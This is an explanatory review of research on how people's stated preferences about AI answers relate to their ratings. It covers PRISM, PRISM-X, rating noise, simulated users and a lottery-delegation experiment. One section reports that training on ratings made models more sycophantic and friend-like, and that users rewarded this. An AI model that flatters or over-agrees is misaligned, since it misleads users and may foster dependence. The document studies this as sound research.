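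Then 1,396 of the participants talked to AI models. The researchers asked each for six conversations, two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn at random from 21, answered each opening message. Participants scored each answer on another slider, from "Terrible" to "Perfect" (1 to 100), and continued with the highest-scoring model. After the conversation, they rated that model's first answer on seven of the eight attributes, rated how much each attribute had influenced their choice, and wrote a few sentences of feedback.

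*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives an example from the dataset. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also much longer and more cautious. A single comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. With thousands of comparisons, researchers can begin to separate their effects, because longer answers aren't always correct or cautious.

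Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't influence the scores, but it seems to have done so anyway. Across 30,049 first answers, each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 2.7 points higher, and a refusal to answer with a score 9 points lower. But the seven text features they examined together explained less than 6% of the variance in scores.

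This analysis compared answers to different questions from different people. If generous raters ask questions that need longer answers, length will look more valuable than it is. The dislike of refusals is also less clear than it appears. When at least one model refused, participants chose an answer that wasn't a refusal 73% of the time, but if one answer in four is a refusal, random choice would avoid it 75% of the time.

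### Comparing answers to the same message

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers only with others in the same conversation, which had the same rater and opening message. They analysed 29,347 first answers, leaving out any with fewer than three words, such as "Jacob Zuma".

They first computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were stand-ins for attributes in the survey. For "factual and informative", for example, they counted numbers and capitalised words, and for safety they counted phrases such as "be careful". The survey didn't cover the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and language typical of refusals and AI disclaimers.

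They then subtracted the conversation's average from each feature and expressed the result in standard deviations. They measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 60 to 120.

The importance scores needed an adjustment too, because many people gave nearly everything a high score. Chen and colleagues subtracted each participant's average from their scores, then divided the results by that participant's standard deviation. For someone with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 90 becomes +1 and a score of 70 becomes -1. The researchers had to leave 33 people out of this part of the analysis because those people had given all seven attributes the same score.

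With these ingredients, the model for a score is:

s(i,c,j) = α(c) + Σ [β(k) + γ(k) × S(i,k)] × x(c,j,k) + μ(m) + π(p) + ε(i,c,j)

- s(i,c,j) is the score that participant i gave answer j in conversation c.
- α(c) is a baseline for the conversation, which absorbs the rater's generosity and the difficulty of the question.
- Σ means adding up over the features, numbered k.
- x(c,j,k) is how much of feature k the answer has, compared with the others in its conversation.
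- β(k) is the weight of feature k, in points per standard deviation, for someone who finds the matching attribute exactly as important as her own average.
- S(i,k) is the adjusted importance that participant i gave to the matching attribute.
- γ(k) is how much the weight changes when that importance rises by one standard deviation. It is zero for the five features that the survey didn't cover.
- μ(m) is an allowance for the AI model m that wrote the answer, and π(p) is one for its position p on the screen.
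- ε(i,c,j) is whatever remains unexplained.

Chen and colleagues used the similarity in meaning between the answer and the user's message as a proxy for helpfulness. They estimated its average weight at 3.69 and its γ at 0.69. An answer that is one standard deviation closer to the message should therefore score about 4.4 points higher if the participant puts helpfulness one standard deviation above her own average, and about 3.0 points higher if she puts it one standard deviation below. If people reward what they say is important, γ should be clearly above zero for most attributes.

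### Importance scores and the text of the answers

Length had the largest weight of any feature. An answer one standard deviation longer than the average for its conversation scored 5.56 points higher, with other features equal. Lists and headings added 1.93 points per standard deviation, and refusal language subtracted 2.14. The table gives the results for the surveyed attributes.

| Attribute | Average importance | Stand-in computed from the text | Average weight | γ |
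|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity to the user's message | 3.69 | 0.69 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words | -0.51 | -0.30 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Absence of defects such as cut-off sentences | 1.58 | 0.13 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Phrases urging caution | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases such as "others argue" | 0.65 | 0.10 |
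| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | -0.07 | -0.24 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the user's self-description | 0.83 | 0.02 |

The average γ is 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true average probably lies between -0.08 and 0.25. Even 0.25 would be tiny compared with the weight of length. Helpfulness was the only attribute with fairly consistent evidence that people rewarded what they had called important. That result was not significant after correcting for testing seven attributes, but it was when the researchers used the original importance scores instead of the adjusted ones.

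The formula allows for each model's average score, so the length result isn't just due to better AI models writing longer answers. The result also held later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model, although the weight fell to 1.84. But people may reward something that tends to come with length, such as an extra example.

At least three things could explain why importance had so little bearing on the weights. People may not know what they reward. The stand-ins may be poor measures of what people mean by words such as "factual". Or what people reward may depend so much on the conversation that a general statement can't predict it. Kirk and colleagues had found only weak correlations between the importance scores and the reasons people gave for their choices. They also noted that someone may care about safety but never raise a subject where it matters.

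### Judging quality from what is visible

Psychologists often study such questions with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* uses the example of an observer guessing a stranger's age from cues such as wrinkles or clothes. Brunswik called a cue's correlation with the stranger's true age its ecological validity, and psychologists call its correlation with the observer's guess cue utilisation. An observer may rely heavily on clothes even if they are a poor guide to age.

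The accuracy of an AI answer is often hidden in the same way. A participant who doesn't know who runs South Africa has to judge the answer by its length, tone and layout. In PRISM, people rated their favourite answer as more factual and informative when it was longer than its rivals. The association was modest, with perceived factuality rising by 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. The corresponding figure was only 0.01 for the density of numbers and capitalised words, the intended proxy for factuality.

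Nobody independently checked the accuracy of the answers, so it is unclear whether length was a valid cue. The survey also combined "factual" and "informative" in one statement, and among answers of around 50 words, a longer one will often be more informative. Someone who said she wanted informative answers and then rated longer ones higher may therefore have been consistent.

A poor stand-in can hide a real link between importance and ratings. Suppose that when an attribute becomes one standard deviation more important to people, its perceived presence in an answer earns an extra point. If the stand-in correlates with that perception at 0.1, and is otherwise unrelated to the scores, the expected γ is about 0.1, almost exactly the average that Chen and colleagues found. In their data, the simple associations between stand-ins and perceptions ranged from -0.01 to 0.09. These figures may be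 too low, because participants rated only their favourite answers and gave most of them high marks. But with stand-ins this weak, the near-zero γ is poor evidence that people don't reward what they call important.

### Models that others saw as strong

Chen and colleagues therefore tried two measures closer to what people perceive. The first was a weighted sum of all twelve text features, with weights chosen to predict how participants rated an attribute. The second used other participants' average opinion of the AI model that wrote the answer, instead of the text. For example, the researchers tested whether people who prioritised safety gave higher scores to answers from models that others saw as particularly safe. To keep participants' own opinions out of the measure, they built it from a random half of the participants and tested it on the other half.

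| How the researchers measured the attributes | Average γ, estimated alone | Average γ, estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Single text stand-ins | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Weighted sums of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's opinions of the AI model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People tended to favour models that others saw as strong on the attributes they themselves had called important. The effect is small compared with the 52-point gap between the lowest and highest scores in a typical conversation. But it is well above zero, and it was larger than the effect for the single stand-ins in all 50 random splits of the participants.

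The seven opinions may reflect only general quality. Their average correlation was 0.92, so a model with a reputation for being factual nearly always had one for being well written too. Chen and colleagues tested this by matching each priority with the wrong opinion, such as the importance of safety with a model's reputation for creativity. The average γ fell from 0.93 to -0.06. When they instead removed what the seven opinions had in common, γ was much smaller, at 0.29, but still clearly above zero, so general quality can't explain the whole result.

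Averaging is harder to rule out as the reason opinions did better than text. A model's reputation averages out individual quirks, as pooled judgements of a headline do. The weighted sums lacked this advantage, and they correlated with new participants' perceptions at only 0.01 to 0.12. People may think about AI answers in broad impressions, which would explain why their stated priorities match reputations better than word counts, or the reputations may just be less noisy. The difference between the weighted sums and the reputations was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

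### Whether people know what they reward

Psychologists have long tested self-insight by comparing the weights people say they use with weights estimated from their judgements. They estimate the weights by fitting a formula like the one for PRISM to each person's judgements separately. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 78 papers that had used such formulas on tasks with a known right answer. The average correlation between a person's judgements and the formula's predictions was 0.80, so people are consistent enough for the method to work.

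The corresponding figure for PRISM is about 0.51, even when the formula accounts for the AI model and screen position. The formula had to use the same weights for everyone because each participant rated only about 21 first answers, whereas people in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth pooled made 88 judgements on average.

According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, the weights people report typically correlate at 0.40 to 0.70 with those their choices imply. But people can do better under favourable conditions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants chose 100 times between two homes or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights they reported and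 the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44.

About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. So people seem to know something about their own choices that an observer can't infer.

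PRISM participants may therefore have had some idea of what they wanted, but their task was harder than the one Morris and colleagues set. Morris and colleagues labelled every attribute in the table, and people described choices they had just made. PRISM participants had to predict what would matter in answers they hadn't seen, and those answers weren't labelled for how factual they were.

The reasons PRISM participants gave after a conversation also suggest that they partly understood their own choices. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was helpful usually also rated it as helpful. The association between a reason and the matching rating was 0.55, compared with 0.045 between a reason and how much longer the answer was than its rivals. Participants may have correctly reported that an answer struck them as helpful without realising that its length contributed to that impression.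 Some of the 0.55 could also come from the wording, since participants answered two nearly identical questions close together.

Asking users why they liked an answer therefore isn't a good way for the developer to find out whether they are rewarding length. She would have to measure the length of the answers herself.

### Requests for shorter answers

The importance questions did not mention length, but the survey had a box for other things participants wanted from an AI model, and several wrote that it should be brief. More participants commented on length in their feedback after a conversation. A rule-based search for such comments found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% had asked for longer or more detailed ones.

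These requests predicted how people scored length in their other conversations. A participant who asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations, and never for longer ones, has an expected weight on length about 3.1 points lower than someone who made no requests (roughly 2.5 instead of 5.6). When Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, the difference shrank to about 1.8 points but remained significant. The relative importance participants gave the seven surveyed attributes did not detectably predict their weight on length.

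Oddly, requests were not detectably related to the scores in the same conversation, possibly because people wrote the requests at the end, after several more turns with the winning model. A participant could rate the longest first answer highest and then tire of that model's long replies.

The rules for detecting requests were also crude. An independent coder agreed with about three-quarters of the requests the rules flagged, but judged that they had missed roughly four in five requests, particularly indirect ones such as a wish for more examples. Random mistakes like these usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, but they can exaggerate it in a particular dataset.

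The requests were about length and the importance scores were about other things, so we would expect the requests to predict the weight on length better, whether or not concrete questions work better than abstract ones. The participants had also seen some AI answers by the time they wrote their requests. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to ask people before their first conversation both how important accuracy is and whether they like short answers, then check how well each reply predicts their ratings.

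Until somebody does, the developer can try adding a question such as "Do you usually want a short answer or a detailed one?" This takes little effort, and she can check the answers against the ratings, since length is easy to measure.

### Predicting the preferred answer

A developer may care more about whether personal information helps predict which answer a user will prefer than about the weights. Chen and colleagues tested this on held-out conversations. They started with a simple model that used the same weights for everyone. Given two answers with different scores, it correctly predicted which had the higher score 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then added different kinds of information.

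| What the researchers changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Added importance scores, linked to the text features | -0.23 |
| Added importance scores, linked to opinions of the AI models | +0.02 |
| Added comments on length and layout from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| Added the person's liking for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Added demographics and experience with AI | -0.55 |
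| Used a more flexible model with no personal information | +1.11 |

Extra information can reduce accuracy because the model may learn chance patterns in the training data that don't hold for new people. None of the ways of using importance scores detectably improved the predictions. Among the gains from personal information, only the one from comments had a 95% range that excluded zero (0.02 to 0.24 percentage points), and with a dozen comparisons, one such result could be luck. If it is real, the model gets 13 more pairs right in every 10,000. The more flexible model, which could capture combinations of features, got 111 more right.

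People differ in their preferences about answer length. The estimated weight on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers overall.

It is hard to identify them from about six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. They showed by simulation that a correlation about this low is to be expected even if people really differ. For length, the simulated correlation was 0.044, which by the reliability formula for headlines means a developer would need around 65 conversations per person to reach a reliability of 0.5. Someone who uses an assistant every day might have that many in a few months, but only if they rated several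 answers in each.

The features people reward also depend on the conversation. Each standard deviation of extra length added 1.68 more points to ratings in controversial conversations than in unguided ones. Length also added more when the participant had written a long opening message. Refusals lowered ratings less in controversial conversations. The weight given to length varied about as much between one person's conversations as between people. So a user who says she likes short answers may mean it and still prefer a long one when she asks about abortion.

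Kirk and colleagues also brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found only marginal gains from tuning a model to individuals. In creative writing, a study of 60 readers, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that stated reading preferences were of limited use for modelling which texts people chose.

### What a better test would need

The evidence that importance scores match the reputations of AI models comes from one dataset and only 21 models. Chen and colleagues wrote down their main tests before running them, including the one that found an average γ of 0.09, but did not publish the plan. They later added the comparison of different measures, the analysis of requests and the full set of prediction tests. With so many possible analyses, some of the smaller results may not hold up in new data.

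The weight on length may not carry over to current assistants either. Half of the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, and 13% stopped mid-sentence because they reached a length limit. When answers are that short, an extra 30 words may add something the reader needs. PRISM can't show whether people also prefer 800 words to 400, and their tastes may have changed after several years of using AI.

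Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that varies concrete features, such as length, separately from attributes that independent judges have assessed. The developer could run a small version by preparing four answers to each of several questions: short and accurate, long and accurate, short with an error, and long with the same error. Before showing users the answers, she would ask how much they care about accuracy and how long they like answers to be.

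If users who say they care about accuracy penalise the errors more than others do, the weak results in PRISM probably came from poor measures of factuality. If they don't, she should check whether they noticed the errors. Users who noticed an error but still rated the answer highly may care less about accuracy than they said. Those who missed it may still care a great deal, so she would do better to have experts check the facts than to rely on these users' ratings.

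## PRISM-X: the same people two years later

Chen and colleagues tried to explain existing ratings. Kirk and colleagues instead used the PRISM ratings to train new models, and in September 2025 they asked 530 of the original participants to try them. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of these participants who used a language model every day rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%.

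### Four models compared blind

Each participant compared four versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was the one Meta had released.
- The pooled model had extra training on the preferences of all PRISM participants.
- The personal model had similar training, but also adapted to the participant's own ratings.
- The prompted model had no extra training, but its instructions described the participant.

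The description gave only demographics, such as age and job, for a random half of participants. For the other half, it also included a summary, written by GPT-4o, of what the person had asked for and preferred in 2023.

The extra training used direct preference optimisation, which calculates an answer's reward from how much the training has changed the probability that the model writes it:

r(answer) = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

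These rewards replace a reward model's scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The difference in reward is 0.46, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred answer is 61%.

The personal model also learned ten extra inputs for each participant. Each input is a list of numbers that the model processes before the user's message, as if it were a word. Each person's inputs are a different mixture of shared components, so the method can learn about someone from fairly few ratings.

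Participants wrote an opening message, saw one answer from each model and chose their favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and made hypothetical bids for a weekly subscription to each. They did this four times, on different kinds of topic. The table shows ratings and bids as differences from the generic model.

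| Model | Share of first choices | Average length of first answer | Rating | Weekly bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 355 characters | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 355 characters | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 characters | | |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 262 characters | -3.6 | -$0.22 |

The personal model's lead over the pooled one was small and fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. When one of the two won the first choice, it was the personal model 53% of the time. In the full rankings after the longer conversations, the personal model was ahead in an estimated 51% of direct comparisons. Its 1.5-point lead in the ratings was significant, but the pooled model had more technical failures than the others. When the researchers excluded all trials with failures, the lead fell to about 0.7 points.

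This small gap suggests that a developer gains most of the benefit of ratings by learning what users in general like. PRISM contained nearly fifty ratings per person, but using them to adapt the model to that person added little. A survey of individual wishes could do much better only if it contained something those ratings had missed.

The gap may understate what personal data can do. Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model may already be partly personal, because people's questions reveal something about them. If users who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, the pooled model can learn to give that kind of answer to anyone who asks about religion. But the personal model's small lead might not come from personal information at all, since its training differed in other ways. Researchers could check this by giving some participants a model adapted to somebody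 else.

### Why the prompted model lost

The prompted model won only 0.80 times as many first choices as the generic one. Its shorter answers could account for almost all of this loss, so the result may not mean that describing the participants made the answers worse. Each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's chance of winning, relative to its rivals, by 1.57. The prompted model wrote the shortest answers, 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which would reduce its relative chance to 1.57^(-0.44), or 0.82.

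By the same calculation, an extra 49 characters would give both the pooled and the personal models 1.25 times as many first choices as the generic model. The pooled model actually won about 1.3 times as many, and the personal model about 1.45 times as many. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal model kept a significant advantage, the pooled model lost more of its lead, and the prompted model was no longer significantly behind in choices or rankings.

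As in the original PRISM data, these adjustments can't show that length itself caused the choices, but they do make the experiment only weak evidence against describing users to a model. The models were also small, and Kirk and colleagues expect the best current ones to make better use of a description. A developer who tries this could tell the model how long its answers should be, so that a change in length doesn't distort the comparison.

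### Stable wishes

In 2023 the participants described in their own words how they wanted an AI model to behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them these statements again, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the statements still held. The researchers invited everyone to edit their statement, and 47% did. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

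The 92% probably overstates how stable these wishes were. Agreeing with your own words on a screen is easier than coming up with the same wishes again, and people may want to appear consistent. A harder test would be to ask people for a new statement first and then compare it with the old one.

Stable wishes about AI may not predict ratings, even though stable intentions to exercise predicted behaviour much better than unstable ones. Stability only means that people say the same thing over time. If every user asks for honesty in both years, the wish is perfectly stable, but the developer can't use it to predict which users will like which answers or to choose between two honest answers. And two people who always ask for clarity may disagree about whether a bulleted list is clearer than a paragraph.

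### When one person's judgements disagree

A survey can't predict ratings well if the ratings are themselves inconsistent. In PRISM-X, participants ranked the four models and then rated them, both times "according to your preferences". They gave their top-ranked model the highest rating in only 68.8% of trials. Two random picks, drawn independently according to the first-choice shares, would match about 26% of the time.

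Ratings and bids agreed slightly more often, with people giving the same model their highest rating and highest bid 72.3% of the time. This suggests the choice of scale doesn't matter much, although people may have chosen bids to fit the ratings they had just given.

Participants' explicit judgements agreed with three behavioural signals only about 30% to 39% of the time, not far above chance. The signals were which model they wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, how many messages they sent it, and how much they typed.

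The low agreement between the ratings and the behavioural signals could mean that the ratings missed something, but the signals were also poor measures of liking. The researchers told participants to talk to every model for long enough to form an opinion. Someone might also type more to a model that keeps misunderstanding her. In a real product, where users can leave whenever they like, staying may be better evidence that they like the model. The low agreement is a reason to collect both kinds of data, but it doesn't show which is right.

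Participants also rated how acceptable it would be for an AI model to learn their preferences in different ways. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages were about 76 for written instructions, 73 for ratings, 64 for full chat histories and 36 for tracking their faces or eyes with a camera. These are stated preferences, so they may not predict which settings people would choose. They still matter if the developer wants users' consent.

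### How noise limits a survey

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much unreliable measures weaken a correlation. His attenuation formula uses their reliability, the share of variance that reflects real differences:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of survey × reliability of ratings)

Suppose the developer's survey has a reliability of 0.8 and a single rating has a reliability of 0.5. Even if what users want perfectly matched what they like, the survey would correlate with ratings at only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.5, she would see about 0.32. A perfectly reliable survey would raise the maximum correlation from 0.63 to only 0.71, while averaging four ratings would raise it to 0.80.

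The ceiling is much lower for one person's taste in length. Simulations by Chen and colleagues imply that an estimate of this taste from six conversations has a reliability of only about 0.08. Even a flawless survey question about length could then correlate with these estimates at no more than about 0.29, so the developer could learn little about the question from a weak result.

The formula assumes that errors in the survey are unrelated to errors in the ratings. If a good mood inflates both a person's survey answers and their ratings on the same afternoon, the observed correlation can be too high.

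The developer could test how reliable her users' ratings are by showing some users the same answers again a few weeks later. The 68.8% from PRISM-X can't replace this test, because it comes from comparing two formats in one sitting. It also depends on how different the models are, since a tiny change of opinion is enough to change the winner when two models are almost equally good.

### Ratings that change between occasions

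In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in the original PRISM data. One participant said "Hello" on three occasions, got the same friendly greeting back, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers found 44 pairs in which someone had scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be "non-attitudes", scores from people who had no real opinion but had to enter a number. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, the neutral answer about West can seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

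These 44 pairs can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%). But in about half of those 136, the answers weren't identical, so some of the score differences may be justified. Even identical answers can reasonably get different scores, since PRISM participants usually saw several answers at once and may have marked down a plain greeting next to a warmer one.

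Wording can also shift ratings in a consistent direction. In a second dataset, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI model were. Two requests asked in different words how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and one person scored them 100 and 0. The average scores were 80 and 65, so part of the difference was common across raters, and averaging over more of them would not remove it.

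Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding or giving less weight to ratings that show no real preference. This could introduce a new bias. In the harm data, the more inconsistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, so removing them would make the remaining group stricter. The measure of inconsistency was also imperfect because it used the spread of a person's scores within a theme such as self-harm, and some of that spread may come from correctly separating mild requests from severe ones.

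*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a proper repeat test, though not with AI answers. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session.

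When given the same choice again, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. Most of the 1,410 participants dropped out or failed attention checks, and those who remained were probably more careful than average.

Some participants may have changed their choices because they reconsidered, rather than by mistake. Many of the steadier participants relied increasingly on the facts they considered most important, either because they had worked out what they believed or because they were tired. The attenuation formula would treat all these changes as noise, whatever their cause. But if people changed their minds for good reasons, a developer should train on their later choices instead of averaging them with the earlier ones.

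Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. When trained on one person's data, the models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. Even for the least stable people, these personal models still beat one trained on everybody's choices, whereas personal data added little in PRISM-X. The kidney study used different kinds of model for personal and pooled data, so the comparison between them is rough. Each person in that study made at least 180 choices based on the same eight facts, which makes personal tastes much easier to learn than from a handful of conversations on different subjects.

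### What training on ratings amplified

A model trained on consistent ratings could still learn undesirable behaviour. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model grade all the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits. They compared the personal and pooled models with the other two models, and estimated how much each trait added to a rating with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change with training on ratings | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
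|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | +0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | 1.11 |
| Taking clear positions | -0.11 | no detectable effect |

Training on ratings made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and people gave higher ratings to both traits. Training also made the models' answers more specific, which was useful and which people rewarded most. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate that specificity added about 2.2 rating points, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7.

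An AI model graded the answers for sycophancy and gave similar scores when the researchers ran it again. This shows that the grades are consistent, but not that people would call the same answers flattering. The links between sycophancy and ratings are correlations, because the researchers didn't vary sycophancy on its own.

Flattery also seemed to build up during conversations. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the user tended to be slightly more sycophantic in the next, and users had a larger effect on the model than it had on them. Kirk and colleagues worry that traits people enjoy for a few minutes could do harm over months, for example by making them dependent on the model or less used to disagreement. Their experiment was too short to test this, but OpenAI has had trouble with sycophancy in a released version of ChatGPT.

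Here, survey answers could be better to train on than ratings. Participants repeatedly mentioned honesty and impartiality in their written statements, and both conflict with excessive agreement. A developer could follow users' stated wishes on flattery and still use ratings to learn which answers are clear and specific.

### Simulated users

Because asking people is expensive, many researchers now use AI models to simulate users. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, written wishes and description of their values. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

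The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and -1 for reversed ones. The last column of the table shows how well the participants' own ratings matched their rankings.

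| | Simulated user read real conversations | Simulated user held its own | Participant's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the group's overall scores | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Same favourite as the participant's ranking | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Average tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The group correlations compare only four models, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The simulated users who read real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, while people ranked the personal one higher. A developer might be able to use these simulated users to tell when one version of her assistant is clearly better than another, but not to choose between two similar versions.

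The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. A tau of 0.11 means they ordered about 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who held their own conversations did no better at picking the favourite than someone who always named the personal model, who would have been right in about a third of trials. The written wishes in the profiles evidently weren't enough for GPT-4o to work out what each person would like. In a separate study that Chen and colleagues cite, language models given demographic profiles also predicted individual survey answers no better than methods that used no language model.

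Part of the problem was the order in which GPT-4o saw the models. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for real participants. The researchers shuffled the order in every trial, so the bias largely cancelled out in the group results but still distorted many individual rankings.

Simulated users also talked about different things. They favoured general policy questions such as universal basic income, while some topics, including abortion and immigration to the UK, came up almost only among real people. Simulated users averaged 3.4 on the ten-point scale for sycophancy, while the participants averaged 1.2. The models also gave more sycophantic answers to simulated users than to real ones, so a developer who tested only on simulated users would misjudge how her assistant behaves.

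GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers have since trained others specifically to imitate users. Before relying on one of these, the developer could have it predict the rankings of a few hundred real users and compare its tau with how well those users agree with themselves. She should also compare its predictions with the rule of always naming the most popular model.

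## Telling an AI agent what you want or showing it your choices

The prompted model in PRISM-X lost to the tuned ones, but researchers and GPT-4o had put together its description of each user, so this is weak evidence about how well people can describe themselves. In an experiment by Ellis and Huang, 267 people wrote their own instructions. They chose between lotteries, told an AI agent how to choose for them, and then made new choices that the agent had to predict.

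### The lottery experiment

In the first part, participants made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. One pair offered a certain $3 or an 80% chance of $4. Another divided both chances by four, offering a 25% chance of $3 or a 20% chance of $4.

Many people take the certain $3 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4 in the second. The standard economic theory of risk, which multiplies the value u of each prize by its probability, rules this out. If winning nothing has a value of zero, preferring the certain $3 means that

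u($3) > 0.8 × u($4)

If someone prefers a certain $3 to an 80% chance of $4, then u($3) > 0.8 × u($4). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u($3) > 0.2 × u($4), so the same person should also prefer a 25% chance of $3 to a 20% chance of $4. Economists call choosing the 20% chance instead the common ratio effect. It makes instructions hard to write, because "play it safe" fits the first choice but not the second.

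Participants could still see their 13 choices, along with figures such as each lottery's average payment, while they wrote their instructions. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, then acted as two agents, one that saw only the choices and one that saw only the instructions. Participants also said which agent they wanted to act for them.

Everyone earned $5 for finishing, plus a bonus. To set the bonus, the researchers picked one of four sets of 13 decisions at random:

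- the decisions of the agent that saw the choices
- the decisions of the agent that saw the instructions
- the decisions of whichever agent the participant had picked
- the participant's own new choices

The researchers then picked one decision from that set and paid out the lottery, so a careless choice or a vague instruction could cost a participant money. When participants made their new choices, they did not know that the researchers would use those choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to make them match their instructions.

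| What the agent had | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs that test for effects like the common ratio effect. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better, so most people probably chose alike and their choices revealed little about them.

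### Why people's instructions did worse

The AI that wrote instructions had the same 13 choices and the same directions as the participants. Since its instructions did almost as well as the choices, Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble putting their preferences into words, while the agent had little trouble following written instructions. But when GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the instructions, accuracy was 71%, no better than with people's own. Instructions can evidently convey most of the information in the choices, but writing good ones isn't easy even for a strong AI model.

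The April 2026 version of the paper, which had 147 participants, also reports that people's instructions predicted only 69% of their first 13 choices, even though they were looking at those choices as they wrote. This was partly because some of the choices were inconsistent. The agent that saw the choices did better only among people who showed the common ratio effect or a similar reversal at least once. Among the others, the two agents did about equally well.

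Alternatively, someone may sincerely write "always take the higher average payment" and then be tempted by a guaranteed $3. She might prefer an agent that sticks to her rule, but the experiment would count an error each time the agent's choice differed from hers. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when statements and choices differ, it may be unclear which reflects a person's true preferences.

People also differ in how well they instruct an AI, a skill that Imas, Lee and Misra call "machine fluency" in *Agentic Interactions* (2025). They found that it varied significantly with the kind of person giving the instructions. A developer who relies on written instructions may therefore serve some users much better than others.

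### Picking the better agent

The agent that saw participants' choices made better predictions for 46% of them. The agent that got their instructions did better for about half of the rest, and the two agents tied for the others. Excluding ties, 56% of participants had picked the agent that was better for them, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.133). If everyone had picked the agent that saw their choices, more than 60% would have been right.

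This doesn't prove that people lack insight, because 13 questions are too few to show which agent is better for a particular person. In the April data, the agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person. One or two answers could decide which agent scored higher, so even someone who knew herself well would often have picked the one that scored lower.

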